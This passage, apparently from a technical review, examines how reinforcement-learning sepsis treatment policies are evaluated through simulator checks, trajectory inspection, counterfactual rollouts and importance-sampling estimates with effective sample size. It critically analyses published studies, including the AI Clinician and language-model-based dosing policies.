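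Simulated and real trajectories can have similar average lengths even when the distributions of those lengths differ. The AI Clinician team had defended its patient model partly by showing that the two averages were nearly the same. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the model from the published code and plotted all the lengths. The real lengths formed a bell shape, apart from a large group that reached the 20-step limit. The simulated lengths were most common at the first step and declined steadily after it, so far too many simulated trajectories ended almost immediately.

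The simulator should also match the real records in the proportion of deaths, discharges and new vasopressor treatments, and in when they occur, both overall and within subgroups. The AI Clinician's model passed the simplest version of this check, because its overall death rate matched the recorded one.

The most demanding test checks how the simulated patient responds to a treatment different from the one the doctors gave. Evaluating a new policy depends on this response.

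The two 2026 papers report little of this sequence. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who had the event than for a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | *EHR-MPC* | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Next-step error | First guess correct for 54.8% of medication events, 31.4% of locations and units, and 27.2% of laboratory results, vital signs and orders | Mean absolute error of 0.316 on normalised variables; AUROC of 0.942 for ventilation |
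| Rollouts under recorded treatments | Not reported | Not reported |
| Distributions and correlations | Not reported | Not reported |
| Event and death rates | AUROC of 0.935 for death in hospital; no simulated death rate | AUROC of 0.804 for death within 90 days; no simulated death rate |
| Response to changed treatment | Predicted mortality after added doses of three kinds of drug | Not reported |

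Neither paper compares its next-step results with a no-change baseline. *EHR-MPC* attributes its better score on medications to staff giving the same drugs repeatedly, the kind of pattern a baseline would also catch. The paper also reports that the model's ten most likely guesses included 82.8 per cent of the distinct events among the next ten. All ten guesses came from a single prediction, so this result doesn't test whether errors build up over multiple steps.

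The AUROC figures are respectable, but they measure only how well a model ranks patients by risk. A model that doubled every patient's predicted risk would have the same AUROC. Both figures also come from real records, so they don't measure whether simulated patients die at the right rate.

A more accurate simulator did not reliably produce a better policy. Wu and colleagues tried four simulator designs, and the most accurate had a next-step error of 0.292. The agent trained with it scored higher than the main version on two off-policy estimates and lower on a third.

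### Response to treatments the doctors did not give

A simulator can reproduce ordinary care perfectly and still be wrong about a new policy. Suppose that half the patients in some recorded state have mottled skin, a sign of shock that the data don't include. Doctors give a vasopressor to every mottled patient, and 40 per cent of them die, whereas 60 per cent would have died without the drug. The other patients don't get a vasopressor, and 10 per cent of them die.

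A simulator built from these records learns that patients in this state die 40 per cent of the time with the drug and 10 per cent without it. Its predictions match the records exactly, including the overall death rate of 25 per cent. If a policy withholds the drug from everyone, the simulator predicts that 10 per cent will die, but the true figure is 35 per cent, the average of 60 and 10. The policy therefore appears to prevent 15 deaths per hundred patients, when it would cause ten more.

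Tests against recorded care cannot detect this, because in the records the doctors' choice of drug is always linked to how the patient's skin looked. Where the records include no similar patients who received a treatment, the simulator's prediction depends only on the form of the model.

Checking how simulated patients respond to treatment requires evidence from outside the health records. For insulin, researchers can use experiments in which they controlled the dose. For sepsis, they could simulate both groups of a completed randomised trial and check whether the difference in deaths matches the trial's result, but neither of the two papers reports doing so.

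*EHR-MPC* includes a test of dose response. The researchers inserted between 1 and 20 extra codes for a drug into the records of patients with serious organ failure, then simulated 24 hours and recorded the predicted risk of death. Some of the results are below.

| Drug codes inserted | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steroids | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
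| Vasopressors | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Antibiotics | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

In the steroid result, the risk falls, rises and then falls again, although the paper describes it as a consistent, monotonic decrease. The test shows that the output changes with the drug codes, but not that the changes are right, because there is no known response to compare them with.

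Some of the numbers are hard to believe. The predicted risk of death with 20 steroid codes is less than a third of the risk with one. The paper calls the trial evidence on steroids contested, which would be surprising if they reduced deaths that much. Predicted risk rises over the first ten vasopressor codes, as one would expect if the model had learned that the sickest patients get the most vasopressor. The paper acknowledges that such confounding may make its simulated courses unreliable under treatments that are rare in the training data.

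### How small errors add up

A simulator that is slightly wrong at each step can be badly wrong about survival. The standard measure of the per-step error is total-variation distance, the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any event at the next step. A distance of 0.02 means that the simulated probability of every such event is within two percentage points of the real one.

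We can pair each real patient with a simulated one who starts in the same state. If the distance is never more than ε, we can arrange the pairs so that, at each step, at most a fraction ε of those still in the same state move to different states. After H steps, at most a fraction Hε of the pairs have separated, and only those can have different outcomes. A survival estimate can therefore be wrong by at most Hε.

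For three days of 4-hour decisions, H is 18. With ε = 0.02, the bound is 18 × 0.02 = 0.36, or 36 percentage points. Using the chance of staying together for all 18 steps, 0.98¹⁸, gives a slightly tighter bound of about 30 points. Both bounds are larger than the 10-point gap between random and optimal dosing in the ICU-Sepsis simulator.

This worst case would require nearly every separated pair to differ in the same direction, for example with the simulated patient alive and the real one dead. Errors usually go in both directions and partly cancel.

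However, the bound holds only if ε covers the error under the new policy's actions, in the states those actions lead to. A test on held-out patients measures the error under the doctors' actions. If the policy gives norepinephrine at a blood pressure where doctors rarely gave it, the error there could be 0.3 while the average on held-out patients stays at 0.02.

An error as small as 0.02 is also hard to achieve with a table of estimated transition probabilities. Suppose a certain dose, given in a certain state, leads to ten equally likely next states. If the records contain 20 patients who got that dose in that state, the estimated probabilities will typically be off by a total-variation distance of about 0.26. Reducing that to 0.02 would take roughly 3,600 patients for that one combination of state and dose.

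### How a policy exploits simulator errors

Random errors in the simulator matter more when the choice of policy depends on them. A learning algorithm compares many possible treatments and keeps the one with the highest predicted return. A treatment can rank first because it is good or because the simulator overestimates its return, so the algorithm tends to select treatments with overestimated returns.

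In one state of the AI Clinician as rebuilt by Ji and colleagues, the patients were mostly stable. Doctors most often gave them 30 millilitres of fluid, roughly what it takes to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The training data contained 161 such cases, and 148 of the patients survived. The learned policy recommended 848 millilitres of fluid plus a vasopressor. Doctors had chosen that treatment six times in this state, and all six patients survived.

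The algorithm ranks a treatment with 100 per cent survival above one with 92 per cent. But if the true rate were 92 per cent for both treatments, a group of six patients would still all survive about 60 per cent of the time. The policy also chose rarely used treatments in other states. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely chosen the policy's treatment. That treatment had an average of 6.4 cases per state, against 154.5 for the doctors' usual one. The usual choice was no vasopressor in 99 of the 100 states, but the policy recommended one in 87. These states accounted for about a quarter of all the transitions in the training data.

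A program that only consults a simulator can make the same mistake. Wu and colleagues gave three general-purpose language models access to their simulator. The models tended to choose treatments that brought quick improvements, such as a rise in blood pressure, without accounting for the later harm from too much fluid or vasopressor. In a sample of 241 patients checked by four people with training in emergency medicine, the three models overdosed between 7.1 and 10.3 per cent of the patients, meaning they gave a high vasopressor dose when blood pressure was already high. SepsisAgent, which had been through the extra training, overdosed 0.8 per cent.

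That is an improvement on a rule the evaluators could write down. The paper's full example is less reassuring. A 76-year-old man arrives with acceptable blood pressure and slightly raised lactate, a sign that his tissues may be short of oxygen. SepsisAgent tries three amounts of fluid in the simulator and picks the largest because it lowers the simulated lactate the most, from 2.6 to 1.3.

When SepsisAgent then prescribes that amount, the simulated patient's lactate is 1.8 and his heart rate is 54. The trial run with the same dose had given 1.3 and 82, so at least part of the difference between the three options was chance variation in the simulator's output. Two simulated days later, his blood pressure and lactate are normal, but SepsisAgent is still prescribing the largest amount of fluid. The simulator then classifies him as well enough to leave intensive care, whereas a real patient given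 that much fluid would be at risk of fluid in the lungs.

*EHR-MPC* tries to guard against exploitation by planning with a version of its model from 40 per cent of the way through training and scoring the result with a later version. Performance dropped modestly, but the policy still did better than the clinicians' policy in the simulation, and the paper concludes that this rules out exploitation.

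That conclusion is too strong. Both versions learned from the same patients, so they probably share the same confounding, and a policy that exploits a shared mistake will score well on both. A possible example is that the planner recommends more steroids than doctors gave when the goal is to reduce deaths. The paper presents this as agreement with trial evidence, but the planner would do the same if the model exaggerated the benefit of steroids. Scoring the policy on a different kind of model, trained on other hospitals' patients, would be a better test, though both models could still share a confounder missing from both sets of records.

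### Trajectory inspection

Ji and colleagues used policies' exploitation of simulator errors as a way to find those errors. If a simulator predicts that a policy will do remarkably well for a patient, either the policy's treatment really is better or the simulator is wrong, and a doctor who reads the patient's notes can often tell which.

The researchers began with 20,090 admissions from the Boston database. From each patient's first recorded state, they ran five rollouts under the learned policy and compared the average simulated outcome with the actual outcome. They then picked a patient from the starting states where the difference was largest. They also looked for states where the policy recommended much more aggressive treatment than doctors usually gave. For each chosen patient, the team, which included a physician, compared the simulated courses with the real vital signs and doses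 and read all the clinical notes.

The patient with the surprisingly good predictions was a man who had collapsed and was admitted with pneumonia and fluid around one lung. He was alive after 90 days in all five rollouts, two of which ended within four hours and another within 12. None of this was credible given his notes. He had advanced lung cancer, and a large tumour was causing both the collapse and the pneumonia. He, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment, and he died soon afterwards. The policy recommended restricting fluid and vasopressors, which could not have treated the tumour.

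The simulator's state had no entry for lung cancer. It also had no way to represent a decision to put comfort first, so the policy's treatment choices were still aimed at survival although the patient's goal had changed.

The other patient was a woman recovering from heart bypass surgery. Twenty hours into her stay, she was doing well, and her doctors had reduced or stopped her fluids and vasopressor. They soon gave her drugs to remove excess fluid, and she went home in good condition five days after the operation. The policy would have restarted both treatments at substantial doses, which risked filling her lungs with fluid.

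In her rollouts, blood pressure also hardly moved in the four hours after a vasopressor dose, although these drugs raise it within about half an hour. Doctors wean patients off vasopressors and watch them before discharging them from intensive care, but in most of the rollouts she left while still on one, and in two she left within four hours of receiving it.

Two hand-picked patients can't show how common a fault is, so Ji and colleagues used the whole dataset to examine the questions raised by the notes. Among real patients who were discharged and survived, 4.9 per cent were on a vasopressor in their last recorded step, compared with 52.8 per cent of simulated ones.

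They traced the early discharges to how the records had been prepared. The AI Clinician's method cuts every stay off after 20 steps and adds an artificial last step to "survived" or "died", depending on the patient's status at 90 days. Many patients were still in intensive care at the cut-off, some of them critically ill. The transition table doesn't track time, so it cannot represent an ending that happens only at step 20. It spreads those endings over the whole stay, which gives a critically ill simulated patient a fair chance of being discharged immediately on the first day.

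A next-step test averaged over all patients could easily miss this fault, and so could a check of the overall death rate. Someone inspecting the simulated courses found it by asking why a man with lung cancer had gone home after four hours. Inspection works best for finding such faults. If the notes had made sense for both patients, that would have been weak evidence for the policy, since the next patient's notes might not have. Inspection also differs from asking clinicians to rate a policy's advice, because here they judge the simulated course.

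### Counterfactual rollouts

An ordinary rollout from the woman's first state simulates a patient like her, without using what her record shows about how she responded later. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, propose a rollout that uses this information. It estimates what would have happened to her under a different treatment if the chance factors in her case had stayed the same.

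They start from a simulator that gives a probability pⱼ for each possible next state j. They assume that nature chooses the next state by adding a random number gⱼ to the logarithm of each probability and taking the state with the largest total:

next state = the j with the largest log pⱼ + gⱼ

If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this procedure reproduces the simulator's probabilities exactly. The numbers gⱼ represent the patient's luck at that step.

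For each step in the record, the program draws sets of random numbers that would have produced the state the patient reached. It then replaces the probabilities with those for the policy's treatment, keeps the random numbers and finds which state now has the largest total. Repeating this gives a whole counterfactual course. The course is identical to the record until the policy's treatment first differs from the doctors', after which it may diverge.

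The weak point is the assumption about how each patient's outcome is determined. Suppose a perfect trial finds that 50 per cent of patients survive without a drug and 60 per cent with it. The trial would give the same result whether the drug saved ten in every hundred patients and harmed nobody, or saved 50 and killed 40.

For a patient who received the drug and lived, the chance that she would have died without it is 10 in 60 if the drug harms nobody, but 50 in 60 if it saves 50 and kills 40. No amount of data can show which is true, because no patient both receives the drug and goes without it.

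The Gumbel assumption settles the matter by ruling out some possibilities. Another outcome can replace the observed one only if the new treatment multiplies its probability by a larger factor than it does the observed outcome's. With two outcomes, this means a treatment that is better on average for patients in a given state never harms any of them. That seems doubtful in sepsis, where a litre of fluid may rescue one patient and overload another who looks identical in the data. Oberst and Sontag say the assumption cannot be tested with data.

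The researchers tested the method on an artificial sepsis simulator with four vital signs and three treatments, in which a fifth of the patients have diabetes. A nearly optimal policy stood in for the doctors and treated 1,000 simulated patients. The researchers then deleted glucose and diabetes from the records and learned a new policy from the remaining data. They could check this policy by running it in the original simulator, where it did worse than the simulated doctors. Both a simulator learned from the incomplete records and weighted importance sampling had estimated that it would do better than them.

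The counterfactual rollouts overestimated the policy's average value just as much, since they came from the same faulty simulator. But they also helped a reviewer choose which charts to look at first, because about 100 of the 1,000 patients had died in the records but most often recovered in their counterfactual courses.

One of those charts was enough to reveal that the policy would have stopped all treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. In the records, patients whose other three vital signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped, because few of them had diabetes. The learned simulator had no glucose variable, so it predicted that this patient would go home too. A reader of the full chart, which includes glucose, would see the danger immediately.

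## Importance sampling: reweighting real patients to judge a new policy

Importance sampling estimates the value of a learned policy from the recorded treatment and outcomes of real patients, without simulating any. It gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the policy would have, gives less or no weight to the others, and then averages the weighted outcomes. The AI Clinician team used a version of this method to choose one policy out of 500 candidates.

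### Where the weight comes from

Suppose a patient passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and receives treatments a₀, a₁, a₂, …. The probability of that course under the clinicians' policy, μ, is the probability of the first state multiplied by two factors for each decision. The first factor is the probability that clinicians choose treatment aₜ in state sₜ, written μ(aₜ|sₜ). The second is the probability that a patient given that treatment in that state moves to the next recorded state.

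Under the learned policy, π, most of this product stays the same. A dose of norepinephrine has the same effect whoever chose it, so only the treatment probabilities change. Dividing the probability of the course under π by its probability under μ cancels everything else and leaves the importance weight of patient i:

wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ)

This cancellation is the method's main attraction, because nobody has to model how sepsis responds to norepinephrine. However, reweighting cannot remove bias from unmeasured confounding.

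### Five patients with two decisions each

A deterministic policy always recommends the same treatment in a given state. Its π is 1 for that treatment and 0 for all others, so a patient who even once received a different treatment has a weight of zero.

| Patient | Treatment matched the policy | Clinicians' probabilities | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both times | 0.5 and 0.4 | 1 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 5 | Survived |
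| B | Both times | 0.8 and 0.5 | 1 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5 | Died |
| C | No | – | 0 | Survived |
| D | No | – | 0 | Survived |
| E | No | – | 0 | Died |

Patient A has a weight of 5 because doctors would give a patient on this course both of those treatments only one time in five. A therefore also stands in for four similar patients whom doctors treated differently.

Let Gᵢ be the patient's return, here 1 for survival and 0 for death. The ordinary estimate divides the weighted sum of returns by the number of patients, n:

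V(ordinary) = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ = 5/5 = 1.0

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead:

V(WIS) = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ = 5/7.5 = 0.67

Three of the five patients survived, so the estimate for the clinicians' policy is 0.6. The learned policy looks better by either formula, but the whole comparison depends on patients A and B, one of whom died.

### Bias and variance

The ordinary estimate is unbiased if μ is right and doctors sometimes gave every treatment the policy recommends. Estimates from many datasets of the same kind would then average out to the policy's true value. But a single dataset can give an impossible estimate. If B had survived too, the estimate would have been 7.5/5, or 150 per cent survival.

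Gottesman and colleagues saw this with real sepsis records. They randomly split the patients into training and test sets 50 times, each time learning a policy from the training set and evaluating it on the test set. The returns could only lie between −100 and +100, but the unweighted estimates varied over a range many orders of magnitude larger.

WIS is a weighted average of the observed returns, so its estimate always stays within their range, but it has some bias in small samples. If only one patient has a weight above zero, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate equals that patient's return, whatever the treatment probabilities were. The bias disappears as the number of patients grows, and Tang and Wiens prefer WIS because it is more stable than ordinary importance sampling. Gottesman and colleagues warn that when the ordinary estimate varies wildly, the weighted one is also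 suspect, because it uses the same weights.

A per-decision estimate reduces the variance in another way. It weights each reward using only the decisions made before that reward arrived:

V(per-decision) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ wᵢ,ₜ rᵢ,ₜ

Here wᵢ,ₜ is the product of the ratios up to and including decision t. A treatment on Tuesday can't affect Monday's blood pressure, so leaving Tuesday's ratio out of the weight for Monday's reward removes noise without adding bias. Suppose patient C matched the policy at the first decision, where doctors gave the treatment half the time, but not at the second. C would have a weight of 2 for any reward between the two decisions and 0 for any reward after the second.

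The weighted per-decision estimate divides by the sum of the weights at each step, so it has the same kind of small-sample bias as WIS. Wu and colleagues report both estimates for SepsisAgent and note that the per-decision version can reduce variance over long stays.

That advantage depends on when the rewards come. In diabetes care, a policy could earn a reward every time the patient's glucose was in range. In most of the sepsis studies, the only reward comes at the end of the stay. By then the weight includes every decision, so the unweighted per-decision estimate is identical to the ordinary one.

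Weights are also hard to compare across stays of different lengths, because a product of 20 ratios tends to be far more extreme than a product of three. Sun and Tang used a per-horizon version of WIS, which normalises the weights at each step among the patients whose records last that long.

### Effective sample size

The weights themselves show how much data an estimate really uses. The standard summary is the effective sample size (ESS):

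ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the five patients, the effective sample size (ESS) is 7.5² / (5² + 2.5²) = 1.8. The ESS would be 5 if all five weights were equal, and 1 if only one weight were above zero.

The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If each outcome has variance σ² and we treat the weights as fixed, the average has variance σ² Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)², which is σ²/ESS. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) likewise describes the ESS as the number of balanced observations that would give an equally precise average.

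If about 20 per cent of patients die, an ESS of 25 gives a 95 per cent margin of error for mortality of about 16 percentage points. An ESS of 100 reduces this to about 8 points, and a margin of 3 points requires an ESS of nearly 700. Few treatments in intensive care change mortality by more than a few points, so a study with an ESS of 25 could not detect a realistic benefit.

A high ESS does not guarantee a good estimate. Suppose a policy gives a new treatment to half of all patients, but doctors gave it to only one in 10,000. A dataset of 500 patients will probably contain nobody who received it. In that case, all 500 got the usual treatment and have the same weight, about 0.5. The ESS is then 500, the highest possible value, even though the data contain no outcomes for the treatment the policy would give to half of patients.

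This problem shows up in the average weight. The weights should average about 1 when μ is right and the data cover the policy's treatments, but here they average 0.5. In a small dataset the average can differ from 1 by chance (it is 1.5 for the five patients above), but in a large one a big gap suggests that one of those conditions fails.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke, evaluated a learned policy on 44,894 patients and found an ESS of 93.6, or 0.21 per cent of the number of patients. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴, which alone would bring the average weight to more than 20 billion.

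The estimate of the clinicians' policy must have been badly wrong for at least some patients, because chance is not a credible explanation for a weight that large. If the true average weight is 1, the probability that a weight exceeds some number c is at most 1/c. The chance that any of 44,894 patients would have a weight that large is therefore less than one in 20 billion.

The same paper cites a rule of thumb that the ESS should be at least 10 per cent of the sample. The percentage is useful for measuring how far the policy departs from normal care, but the precision of the estimate depends on the absolute ESS. For 500 patients, 10 per cent is an ESS of only 50, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points around an estimated mortality of 20 per cent.

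### Why long stays leave so few patients

If doctors agree with a deterministic policy 70 per cent of the time, independently at each of 18 decisions, the share of stays that match it throughout is 0.7¹⁸, or about 0.16 per cent (roughly 3 stays in 2,000). Even with 90 per cent agreement, only about 15 per cent of stays would match.

In real data, agreement at one step makes agreement at the next more likely, because a patient who needs no vasopressor at noon probably needs none at four. More patients therefore match the policy at every step than calculated above, but those patients are unusual. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test data, and on average only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. (They call this count the effective sample size, but the ESS from the formula above can't be higher than the count and is usually lower.) Those 25 patients stayed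 for an average of 3.7 time steps, compared with 13 for all patients.

The researchers then tried the deterministic policy closest to the doctors' practice. It always gives the treatment that doctors chose most often for patients in the same state. Only 167 patients had treatment that matched the policy at every step, and their stays averaged six steps. So evaluating even a policy that recommends nothing unusual leaves out about 96 per cent of the patients.

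The patients with nonzero weights can make a bad policy look good. Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, and it seemed to beat every other policy, including the doctors', on the weighted per-decision estimate. Only patients who had received neither treatment had a weight above zero, and most of them had never been very ill.

In principle, the weights should correct for this. A severely ill patient whom doctors left untreated would have a very large weight, because doctors almost never leave such patients untreated. But a dataset may contain no such patient to reweight. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* makes the same point about a policy that withholds treatment from critical patients. The weights of the critical patients whom doctors did treat fall towards zero, which removes most of the deaths from the calculation.

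Selecting among many policies makes the problem worse. Sun and Tang plotted WIS against ESS for their candidate policies and found that WIS scores were close to 100 per cent survival where the ESS was small and fell as the ESS rose. We would expect this from chance. Only 5.9 per cent of their patients died, so a group of ten would all survive about 54 per cent of the time. A researcher who picks the highest score will tend to pick a policy whose few matching patients all happened to live. Sun and Tang guarded against this by requiring a minimum ESS, but they set it by hand because no standard exists.

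### Estimating the clinicians' policy

When the number of states is limited, researchers can estimate μ by counting how often doctors chose each treatment in each state. When the state is a long list of measurements, they usually train a classifier to predict the doctors' choice, or count what doctors did in the most similar recorded states.

Small errors in estimating μ compound because the weight is divided by μ at every decision. If the estimate is 10 per cent too low at each of 18 decisions, the final weight is 6.7 times its correct value. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves that the resulting bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

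An estimate of μ therefore has to be calibrated, meaning that when it gives a dose a probability of 0.2, doctors gave that dose about 20 per cent of the time. Predicting the most likely dose accurately is not enough. An overconfident model might assign a probability of 0.99 to the usual dose and 0.0004 to another that doctors give 2 per cent of the time. It would almost always predict the dose that doctors gave, but a patient who received the rarer one would get a weight 50 times too large.

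Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) wrote the standard early study of this problem, *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*. They began with an artificial task in which a program moves around a map for 15 steps, so they knew the true μ. An average error of only 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could change a policy's estimated value by more than 50 per cent.

They then compared several models of doctors' decisions in sepsis. For each of 500 test states, they measured the total-variation distance between each model's probabilities and the actual treatments of similar patients. Among the least ill patients, the distance was 0.213 for a neural network and 0.129 for a nearest-neighbour model. Among the most severely ill, who were the fewest and for whom the decisions mattered most, it rose to 0.426 and 0.199. The comparison somewhat favours the nearest-neighbour model,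 because the researchers also used nearest neighbours to define the correct answer.

A second experiment avoided that circularity. Raghu and colleagues divided the patients into two groups and used the first group's treatment pattern as the policy to evaluate on the second. They could then check the estimate against the first group's real outcomes. When they split the patients at random, the mean squared error of the WIS estimate was 2.48 with the nearest-neighbour model and 4.04 with the neural network. When they put half of the patients who had never received vasopressors into one group and everyone else into the other, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65.

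Later studies have often followed this advice. Sun and Tang used nearest neighbours for their evaluation, partly because a neural network gave a low ESS. They set the number of neighbours at five times the square root of the number of rows, or about 1,600 for 100,000 rows. A higher ESS doesn't necessarily mean a better model, because averaging over more patients produces fewer extreme probabilities and so raises the ESS, even if it mixes patients whom doctors would treat differently.

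They chose this setting by AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration. They also point out that the field has no accepted standard for judging an estimate of μ.

An estimated μ can work better than the true one. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating μ from the same data used for the evaluation often reduced the error. Suppose doctors give a drug with a probability of exactly 0.5, but by chance 60 of the 100 patients in the data received it. For a policy that always gives the drug, the true μ produces 60 weights of 2, which add up to 120 for 100 patients. The estimated μ of 0.6 produces 60 weights of 1.67, which add up to 100. Estimating μ helps correct for chance imbalances in treatment like this one, but it doesn't fix a poorly calibrated model.

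### Softened policies

Researchers often soften a deterministic policy before evaluating it, so that one disagreement with the doctor doesn't reduce a patient's weight to zero. Tang and Wiens describe the usual method, which gives the recommended treatment a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With a typical ε of 0.01 and 25 dose combinations, each of the 24 that aren't recommended has a probability of about 0.0004. If a patient received one of those 24, and doctors give it 30 per cent of the time, the mismatch multiplies the patient's weight by 0.0014, so the patient still counts but has almost no effect on the estimate.

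Sun and Tang instead mixed the recommendation with the clinicians' policy, in proportions of 0.9 and 0.1. A mismatch then multiplies the weight by 0.1. In the five-patient example, suppose C, D and E each had one mismatch and one match, and doctors gave the matching treatment half the time. Their weights would rise from 0 to 0.19, and the ESS from 1.8 to 2.1.

The estimate now applies to the softened policy, not the one the researchers want to use. Over 18 decisions, the softened policy would use the clinicians' policy at least once in 85 per cent of stays. If the learned policy is dangerous, the softened one may still look acceptable because some of its decisions come from the clinicians' policy.

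A smaller ε brings the two policies closer together but restores fewer patients. Tang and Wiens tested several values of ε in a sepsis simulator, using WIS to choose among candidate policies. The choices were most reliable when ε was 0.1 and slightly less reliable when it was much smaller or larger. They tested only the choice between policies, which can be right even when the estimates of the policies' values are wrong.

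### Clipped weights

Clipping sets a maximum for the weights. If we clip the five patients' weights at 3, patient A's weight falls from 5 to 3 and B's stays at 2.5. The ESS rises from 1.8 to 2.0, although the data contain no new information. The WIS estimate drops from 0.67 to 0.55, so the learned policy now looks worse than the doctors.

Clipping the weights reduces variance but biases the estimate. It reduces the influence of the patients who are most informative for the comparison, those whose treatment was most typical of the new policy and least typical of the doctors. An ESS calculated after clipping can therefore be falsely reassuring.

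The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to the ratio at each decision or to the product of all the ratios. A limit of 20 on each ratio still allows a weight of 8,000 after three decisions. Sun and Tang limited the product to 1.438 raised to the power of the number of decisions. The maximum weight is then about 690 for 18 decisions and about 4 trillion for 80, so the limit barely restricts the weights for long stays divided into 1-hour steps.

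### Bootstrap intervals

To calculate a bootstrap interval, researchers draw patients from the dataset at random, with replacement, until they have a new dataset of the same size. They compute the estimate again on the new dataset, repeat both steps hundreds of times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the estimates.

For the five patients, about a quarter of the new datasets would include A but not B and give a WIS estimate of 1, and another quarter would include B but not A and give 0. The interval therefore runs from 0 to 1, which fairly reflects how little the data show. But if B had also survived, every dataset with a usable estimate would give 1. The interval would shrink to a single point, suggesting certainty that the policy saves everyone, from only two patients. Resampling can't show what would have happened to matching patients who are not in the data.

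Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*. Their policy chose the dose of dexmedetomidine, a sedative, every six hours. The reward was +1 for a stay without delirium and −1 for a stay with it. To compute WIS, they estimated μ by logistic regression and softened the policy with an ε of 0.01.

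On 2,531 admissions in Seoul, the effective sample size was 3.33. The policy's estimated value was −0.475 (interval −3.197 to 1.222), compared with 0.283 for the clinicians. Across the five test groups that made up these admissions, estimates ranged from −0.902 to 1.086, a spread almost as wide as the full range of possible returns.

On 274 admissions in Salzburg, the effective sample size (ESS) was 8. The policy scored 0.923, with an interval from 0.005 to 2.667, while the clinicians' interval ran from −0.355 to −0.139. Much of the policy's interval is impossible because no stay can earn more than 1, so the lack of overlap between the intervals isn't clear evidence for the policy. A true weighted average would stay within the range of the returns, so the calculation must have divided by something other than the sum of the weights.

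Lee and colleagues list the Salzburg result as a strength of their study, but it should not count as one because, as they also state, both effective sample sizes are too small to evaluate the policy with reasonable certainty.

### A language-model policy evaluated mostly on two patients

Pei and colleagues applied these methods to a sepsis policy built from a language model. Importance sampling can't evaluate a chatbot's free-text advice because the advice has no π(a|s). They therefore restricted the model's output to valid dose codes and read off its exact probability for each of the 25 dose combinations.

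They first trained the language model to imitate doctors. At each decision, the policy draws eight suggestions from it, and a separate network picks the one with the highest predicted return. (It first sets aside suggestions on which its two internal estimates disagree too much, unless that would leave none.) The final probability of each combination a is

π(a) = F(a)⁸ − F⁻(a)⁸

where F(a) is the language model's total probability for combinations that rank no higher than a, and F⁻(a) is the total for those that rank lower. The subtraction leaves the probability that the best of the eight suggestions is a.

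This step makes the policy's choices very different from the doctors'. The policy chooses the top-ranked combination 34 per cent of the time if the language model gives it a probability of 0.05, and chooses the bottom-ranked combination about 3 times in a million if the model gives it a probability of 0.2.

Pei and colleagues tested the policy on 500 Boston patients, who averaged just under ten decisions each. They clipped the ratio at every decision to between 1/20 and 20, and 47 per cent of the ratios needed clipping. If μ is right, the ratios should average 1, so at most 5 per cent can be above 20. The other clipped ratios were below 1/20, so in roughly four decisions out of ten the doctors gave a dose that the policy was at least 20 times less likely to choose than they were.

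The effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500. One patient had two-thirds of the total weight, and the published figures imply that two patients together had at least 87 per cent. The other policies in the study did no better.

| Policy | ESS out of 500 | Ratios clipped |
|---|---|---|
| Best of eight suggestions | 1.9 | 47.1% |
| Language model without training on doctors' doses | 2.1 | 88.9% |
| Network that predicts returns, used alone | 1.1 | 91.8% |
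| Random doses | 1.0 | 0.8% |
| Numerical imitation of the doctors | 2.5 | 0.2% |

The last two rows show that a few weights can be enormous even when clipping is rare, because many moderate ratios multiply together. The imitation policy used the same type of network as the estimate of μ and was trained on the same doctors' decisions, but it had a different random starting point and somewhat sharper probabilities. Those differences were enough to reduce the effective sample size from 500 patients to 2.5. On a scale from −1 to 1, the study's main estimate was −0.48 for the imitation policy and 0.67 for the doctors themselves. The interval for the imitation policy ran from −0.82 to 0.90, which is too wide to show whether copying the doctors was very bad or very good.

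The best-of-eight policy scored 0.88 on a doubly robust estimate, which combines the weights with a model of returns. That is 0.21 higher than the doctors' score, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.30 for the difference. Fitted Q evaluation also favoured the policy. The interval looks narrow for an effective sample size of 1.9, and it leaves out any error in the fitted models because the bootstrap kept them fixed.

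The effect is also suspiciously large. Pei and colleagues caution that their values are not changes in mortality, but we can roughly convert them to mortality rates using the discount factor of 0.99 and the average length of stay. A value of 0.88 corresponds to a mortality of about 2 per cent, whereas 15 per cent of these patients died.

Removing the clipping lowered the policy's score only from 0.881 to 0.877. Pei and colleagues correctly describe the two results as similar, but both depend on the same few patients and the same model of returns.

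They acknowledge that the ESS was low for every policy that departed from their estimate of μ, and they call for prospective evaluation before any clinical use. They cite the ESS of 3.33 in the Seoul sedation study as evidence that low ESS is common, not as a standard for their own result.

For a second hospital, in Beijing, they changed the method. They had 571 patients and considered only the five vasopressor levels. Before evaluating a policy, they mixed it with the local clinicians' policy:

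π(mixed) = μ + λ(π − μ)

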